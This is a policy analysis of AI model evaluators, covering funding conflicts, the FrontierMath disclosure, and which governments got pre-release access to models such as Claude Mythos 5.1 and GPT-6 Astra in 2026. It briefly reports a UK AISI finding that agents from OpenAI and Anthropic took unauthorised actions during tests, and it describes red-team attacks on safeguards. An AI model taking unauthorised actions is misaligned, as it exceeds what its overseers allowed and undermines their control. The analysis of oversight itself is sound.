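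METR probably can't avoid such ties altogether. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers. Gyges suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to review its conflicts and publish the result. That would cost little compared with $71 million, and it would replace METR's general disclosures with an outsider's account of who had recused themselves from what. It wouldn't answer his other objections, that METR is too small to watch a company with thousands of employees and that Anthropic can send it away.

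### FrontierMath and the late disclosure

An organisation that relies mainly on grants may still not be open about its other income. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, created FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems on which developers now compete. It published the benchmark in November 2024 but did not disclose that OpenAI had funded the work until December, around the time OpenAI announced a record score for its o3 model. Epoch AI later acknowledged that its agreement with OpenAI had prevented it from disclosing the funding earlier.

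The funding didn't make the score wrong, but people who had praised FrontierMath as an independent measure or written problems for it did not know that a company with a stake in the results was paying for it. Epoch AI's reputation as a grant-funded group probably made them less likely to ask. Epoch AI's *Support us* page now says that the group partnered with OpenAI on the benchmark and takes money from AI companies such as Google, as well as grants and donations.

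Other evaluators could face the same restriction, because OpenAI's standard confidentiality terms could cover the fee. An evaluator could protect itself by accepting only contracts that let it disclose who paid for the work, and how much, from the day it publishes.

### Whether one kind reports more harshly

Nobody has published a comparison of how harshly contractors and nonprofits judge the same model. The best-known harsh findings come mostly from nonprofits, from Apollo, and from UK AISI, but nonprofits also publish more, because part of their purpose is to inform the public. A contractor's client usually gets the report first and may publish only a summary, so the four unnamed firms that tested Astra's safeguards may have written blunter reports than any METR has released.

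Clients hire security firms to find successful attacks, and a firm that finds nothing may look incompetent. Its commercial interest may therefore favour harsh findings, as long as they stay private. The pressure to be lenient is stronger when the developer wants to use the conclusion in public, for example to support a claim that a model is safe to release. Faculty's alignment assessments could be used that way, while Irregular's hacking challenges mostly measure a model's ability.

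The closest evidence on payment comes from the bond market. After S&P began charging bond issuers, it raised its ratings to match those of Moody's. This is some reason to expect paid evaluators to be more lenient. But a bond issuer always wants a high rating, whereas a developer paying for attacks on its safeguards often wants to know where they fail. The result is probably most relevant to public judgements about a developer's overall safety, and least relevant to private tests that help its engineers.

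To learn how the source of payment affects evaluators' judgement, researchers could vary who pays within each kind of organization. Giving the same saved model to a contractor and a nonprofit would show less, since a difference in their findings could come from skill. Researchers could recruit contractor teams and nonprofit teams with similar experience, tell half of each kind that the developer was paying them and half that an independent fund was, and ask them all to assess the same evidence. A difference between the halves would show the effect of the payment source. Any team that didn't believe what it was told about the money would weaken the result.

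## Why some national AI institutes get early access and others do not

Taxpayers fund national AI institutes, so the doubts about fees and donors don't apply to them. But an institute can test an unreleased model only if a developer shares it, and the British and American institutes have by far the fullest public record of receiving such models. In September 2026, even the British institute's access turned out to depend on the White House as well as the developers.

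### The American and British agreements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after release, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the announcement by its parent agency, NIST. The institute planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. NIST mentioned no penalty for a company that withheld a model.

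CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under updated memoranda, a spokesperson said in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased advanced models. Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed. NIST didn't name the models or say how many of the tests took place before release. The agreement is a change for xAI, which commissioned no outside tests in 2025, but it doesn't establish that CAISI has tested any particular xAI model.

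UK AISI also works by voluntary agreement. It had tested over 30 models, before or after release, by October 2025, according to a parliamentary answer by Kanishka Narayan, a junior technology minister (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). The government won't list them. In January 2026 an MP mentioned that Google DeepMind had given the institute early access to Gemini 3, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same for their latest models. Narayan (2026, *Artificial Intelligence*) replied that the government gives no running commentary on such matters. In March he gave the same answer to a request for information about the institute's assessment of xAI's Grok, citing "commercial and security sensitivities" (Narayan, 2026). This policy protects companies' secrets, but it also means the public will not usually hear when a developer refuses access.

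Developers have published more about what the institutes receive than about why they receive it. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that UK AISI had been attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse since May. OpenAI gave the institute helpful-only models, unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and the chain of thought of the models that monitor users, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met roughly once a week, and UK AISI filed more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI learn how the system was built, but CAISI attacked the version already on sale. Its attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

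In the same account, OpenAI said it wanted to work with "allied governments" that have deep expertise in machine learning, national security and metrology, the science of measurement. Of the accounts cited here, this one comes closest to stating a developer's criteria for choosing a government evaluator.

### Which governments have tested unreleased models

The table covers models not yet available to the public, including those a developer had released only to selected organisations. A dash means that the accounts cited here leave the point unclear, not that the developer refused that government or that no test took place.

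| Government body | Developers whose unreleased or restricted models it has tested | Legal power over developers |
|---|---|---|
| US CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic; agreements also cover Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | None under the agreements, though other parts of the US government can restrict exports |
| UK AISI | OpenAI and Anthropic; also Google DeepMind, according to the question in Parliament | None |
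| EU AI Office | – | Can demand access, and developers that refuse risk a fine |
| ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | Anthropic | – |
| Institutes of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea | – | – |
| Germany, India and China | – | – |

The table's many dashes limit what it can explain, because governments may keep tests secret, as Britain often does, and developers may not name everyone they work with. Zhipu AI would not identify the organisations it planned to share a model with in 2025, which could have included a Chinese government body.

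Belonging to the same international network as the UK and the US doesn't appear to bring early access. The seven countries in the fifth row belong to this network of institutes, which was founded in November 2024 and also includes the EU. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members have since concentrated on the science of measurement. They have agreed, for example, that evaluators should state what a test is for and make it repeatable. The institute does not mention any sharing of unreleased models in its account. Adan and colleagues found that the EU AI Office ran tests designed by others in the network's joint tests. Members can gain useful practice this way without being chosen by a developer.

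### Claude Mythos Preview and its successors

Anthropic restricted its Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking, to approved partners in an industry group called Project Glasswing. Britain's access changed within five months.

| Model | UK AISI | Other government bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Tested its hacking ability | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 (by June 2026) | Allowed to test it | The US government reviewed it; ENISA began testing in September |
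| Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) | No access before launch | ENISA had no access |
| GPT-6 Astra (3 September 2026) | Tested it before public release | – |

UK AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in April. The model was the first to complete the institute's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. UK AISI first had an early copy, and Mowshowitz noted in thezvi's *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance* that the institute later reported a substantial gap in ability between that copy and a newer one. Ten attempts on an early copy can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they are a poor guide to how reliable the finished model will be.

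In June the US government imposed temporary export restrictions on Mythos 5 and its sibling Fable 5, which cut off foreign users. To end them, Anthropic tightened its safeguards and offered the US government expanded early access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. In July CNBC reported that the administration would now have to approve the lists of organisations allowed to use such models from OpenAI and Anthropic. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called companies' participation "voluntary", according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. Anthropic had just lost its foreign customers for several weeks, so it may have treated a government request much like an order.

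The Financial Times reported that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before launch but gave access to comparable American organisations. It was apparently the first major model that a developer had kept from the institute. UK AISI had tested the earlier Mythos 5 while Anthropic was restricting that model to selected American organisations. Ticong, in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that this earlier access makes the decision on Mythos 5.1 harder to explain.

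On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. Stan (2026) writes in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* that the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that this order of testing had been the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

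Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision, and the request became known three weeks after the launch, so the reports don't prove that one caused the other. But Anthropic said in its launch announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access, which suggests the government was already involved.

The American reason makes some sense for a model that can find flaws in software, because American organisations that get it first have time to fix their systems before anyone else can use it against them. But it justifies delaying a wide release better than excluding a foreign institute, whose testers would add far less risk than a launch abroad. Delaying the institute's access also deprived the US of a second opinion. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thinks UK AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI and called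 the decision a "worrying precedent".

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the request within about three weeks. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) relayed that American developers could again give UK AISI early access without going against the White House. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had responded to Reuters' request for comment. It is unclear from these accounts whether UK AISI then received Mythos 5.1.

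### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI let UK AISI test Astra for unauthorised attacks and sabotage before releasing the model on 3 September. Two days earlier, Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 without prior testing by the institute. UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He cited the Astra tests as evidence that the institute still had the "trusted relationships" it needed, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

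Both cases involved the same institute. Its staff, budget, security and standing as an ally did not change in two days, so none of these can explain why it received one model and not the other. The models' hacking ability alone cannot explain it either, since Astra is also strong at hacking.

OpenAI and Anthropic had different release plans for their models. OpenAI was about to put Astra on general sale, so early access put the British government only slightly ahead of the public. Anthropic was giving Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards, only to approved partners, so UK AISI would have had a model that most of the world could not buy. That would give the White House more reason to object, although the same had been true of Mythos 5. Anthropic's relations with the administration also differed from OpenAI's because it had just been through the June restrictions.

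The official's claim about every new frontier model is hard to reconcile with Astra's testing unless the US government tested Astra first and finished in time for the British tests, which is possible. OpenAI named UK AISI among Astra's evaluators, but the accounts cited here contain no mention of an American government test. If there was none, the policy was applied less consistently than the official suggested.

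The White House request explains Anthropic's treatment of UK AISI better than retaliation for criticism does. In August the institute reported that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents took unauthorised actions during its tests, and Mythos 5 was one of the models involved. The timing is consistent with retaliation, but the same report criticised OpenAI, which let the institute test Astra soon afterwards.

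### How well the explanations fit

The best explanation for which institutes got early access in 2026 is whether the developer was based in their own country. CAISI, the American institute, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Its director was fired in April within days of being hired, his replacement resigned a few months later, and it still had no permanent head in November. Yet the White House could ask that American officials see the new models before the better-funded British institute did.

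Home jurisdiction matters largely because it gives a government legal power over the developer. The US government can stop an American company from serving foreign customers, as it did in June, and Anthropic offered it more access to end the dispute. Britain has no comparable power over OpenAI or Anthropic. It might have more influence over Google DeepMind, which is based in London but belongs to an American company. Britain's early access to Gemini 3 is consistent with this, but DeepMind could also have had other reasons for granting it.

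Money and skill probably explain how Britain got access at all. *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, described UK AISI as the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world. A company has reason to invite back an institute that can file a dozen detailed reports on its safeguards, while a less skilled one would take up the company's time and give it little in return. The September request shows that skill doesn't override an objection from Washington. Separating the effect of skill from the effect of being a US ally would require an example of an allied government with a small institute that has asked for access, and the public record doesn't contain one.

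Governments can also offer developers information that private evaluators usually lack. A realistic test of whether a model would help someone build a weapon may depend on such information. UK AISI counts this as an advantage of state evaluators, because modelling these risks in detail often requires highly sensitive information about threat actors. In the US, CAISI's agreements allow tests in classified environments. CAISI also convenes a taskforce with experts from the departments of defence and energy and the National Security Agency, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. Institutes without links to their countries' security agencies would have less to offer. This might explain some of the dashes in the table, but the sources don't say which institutes have such links.

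Being a US ally seems necessary for early access but not sufficient. OpenAI spoke of allied governments in 2025, and its policy paper on working with other countries said that working closely with the US government "best advances democratic AI". That makes it unlikely to offer unreleased models to a government that Washington considers hostile. But Britain, one of the closest American allies, still lost access to Mythos 5.1. In July, a House of Commons committee had warned that the UK might not be able to count even on its allies. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that researchers gave MPs evidence on the same point the day before.

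Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, expects the relationship to deteriorate. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and wrote that any British AI strategy relying on UK AISI beyond the next two years is "unserious". The October reversal is some evidence against his prediction. But if one office in Washington can suspend access and restore it within weeks, a British government can't plan around that access with much confidence.

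Publishing critical findings doesn't seem to decide which institutes get early access. OpenAI went on giving models to both UK AISI, which has published several awkward reports, and CAISI, which by August had stopped publishing its reports. OpenAI has also asked for CAISI to be strengthened, but it has its own reasons for that. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems under a single national regime, which would spare OpenAI from dealing with different rules in each state.

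### Whether developers avoid a regulator that can fine them

Unlike CAISI and UK AISI, the EU AI Office can demand access to a model under Article 92 of the AI Act, and a developer that refuses risks a fine. Developers therefore have a reason not to offer the Office a model voluntarily, because it could open an investigation into a flaw that UK AISI would report privately to the developer's engineers.

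The best evidence that fear of fines affects access is that ENISA, not the AI Office, is the EU body known to have tested a restricted Anthropic model. ENISA advises on cybersecurity and doesn't enforce the AI Act. Even so, Anthropic agreed only after months of talks, and didn't give ENISA Mythos 5 until September, after the newer Mythos 5.1 had launched. However, Mythos is a hacking model, so Europe's cybersecurity agency would be the natural tester even if nobody feared a fine. The American export restrictions could also account for much of the delay.

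The AI Office might be missing from developers' lists of evaluators simply because the EU's code of practice lets developers choose who tests their models. A company can meet its obligations with a private evaluator, without inviting the regulator. Avoiding the Office's tests would gain a developer little in the long run, because the Office can demand access if it doubts what the company has told it.

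Developers don't seem to avoid every government that can hurt them. CAISI belongs to the US Commerce Department, which administers most American export controls, and developers kept working with it throughout 2026. Anthropic responded to the June restrictions by offering more access. But a developer can delay a European launch more easily than it can escape its home government's authority, so its behaviour towards the US government is a poor guide to how it would treat the EU.

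Developers might still be less candid with a regulator than with an institute that has no powers. OpenAI met UK AISI every week, rebuilt test versions to suit it and showed it the weak points in OpenAI's monitoring. A company's lawyers would be unlikely to approve all of that for an agency that could use the results against the company. Britain has so far kept testing and regulation apart. When asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark answered that existing expert regulators were best placed to regulate most AI systems where people use them (*AI Security Institute*, Clark, 2025).

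The EU could test whether developers are avoiding the AI Office by publishing, after each launch, whether the developer offered the Office early access, whether the Office asked for it, and how long the developer took to reply. If companies regularly gave models to UK AISI and CAISI but made the AI Office wait, fear of fines would become a much more likely explanation.

### Public and private evaluators

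Governments that can't get models from developers might ask whether they need to test them, since private evaluators already do. *Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein, Milan Gandhi and colleagues, compares nine auditing systems in other industries and recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical tests of advanced models, especially those that need grey-box or white-box access. These tests involve sensitive information, the possible harm is severe, and checking a developer's claims costs a lot. A private market under public oversight could more efficiently handle black-box tests and audits of a company's governance and security, which are well established elsewhere.

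In the embedded arrangements of 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and OpenAI gave nonprofits and companies their deepest access to training records and staff. None of the embedded evaluators they named is a government body. UK AISI has had helpful-only models and details of safeguards, which is much more than ordinary black-box access, but nobody has reported that it spent months working inside a developer's offices.

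Stein and colleagues also think that large jurisdictions such as the EU or the US may need hundreds of staff for this work, as in nuclear safety. If each expert cost $250,000 a year, CAISI's $10 million budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The British institute, with about eight times the money, could hire about 320 people on the same terms. That would only just reach the hundreds, and would also leave nothing for the large amount of computing that testing requires.

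Public funding doesn't free an institute from the pressure to keep a developer's goodwill. If a developer cut off a government institute's access, its staff would still be paid, but the institute might lose its purpose and its standing with ministers. UK AISI has a good deal to lose from a quarrel with a developer because the UK has made access to frontier models an important part of its approach to AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham was promoting the institute at the United Nations in the same week that the American request became public.

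Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, wrote after the Mythos 5.1 decision that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth", and argued that governments should make independent testing mandatory. A British government spokesperson did not criticise Anthropic and stressed that the institute still worked closely with it. Officials may have responded mildly because they thought the White House was responsible, and what a press office says about access is different from what testers write about a model. UK AISI's published findings on GPT-5.5 and on the agents' unauthorised actions show no sign of softening.

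Unlike METR and Apollo, a government can also change the law. Britain could forbid the sale of a frontier model until UK AISI had tested it. This would work for a model like Astra, which OpenAI wanted to sell in Britain, but not for one like Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic was not offering to British customers. A British law also could not force an American company to send a model abroad if the US government forbade it.

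National institutes also face pressure from their governments, which private evaluators mostly escape. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that officials at CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others hope the closer relationship will bring it more money and attention. Neither the former officials nor the critics pointed to a finding that anyone had changed.

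Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that after an executive order in June, some officials thought the administration had given CAISI's work to another group, and that CAISI's ability to publish was in doubt. In August the White House finalised a framework for reviewing models before release but decided not to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The review covers only closed models, whose developers keep control of them, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). It therefore excludes models with published parameters, which a developer can't recall.

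This kind of secrecy is reasonable for the details of a hacking or biology test. But a government can't reassure the public by testing models if it keeps the results secret, however good its access. METR has had to negotiate redactions with the companies it examines, yet it has published far more about their models in 2026 than CAISI has.
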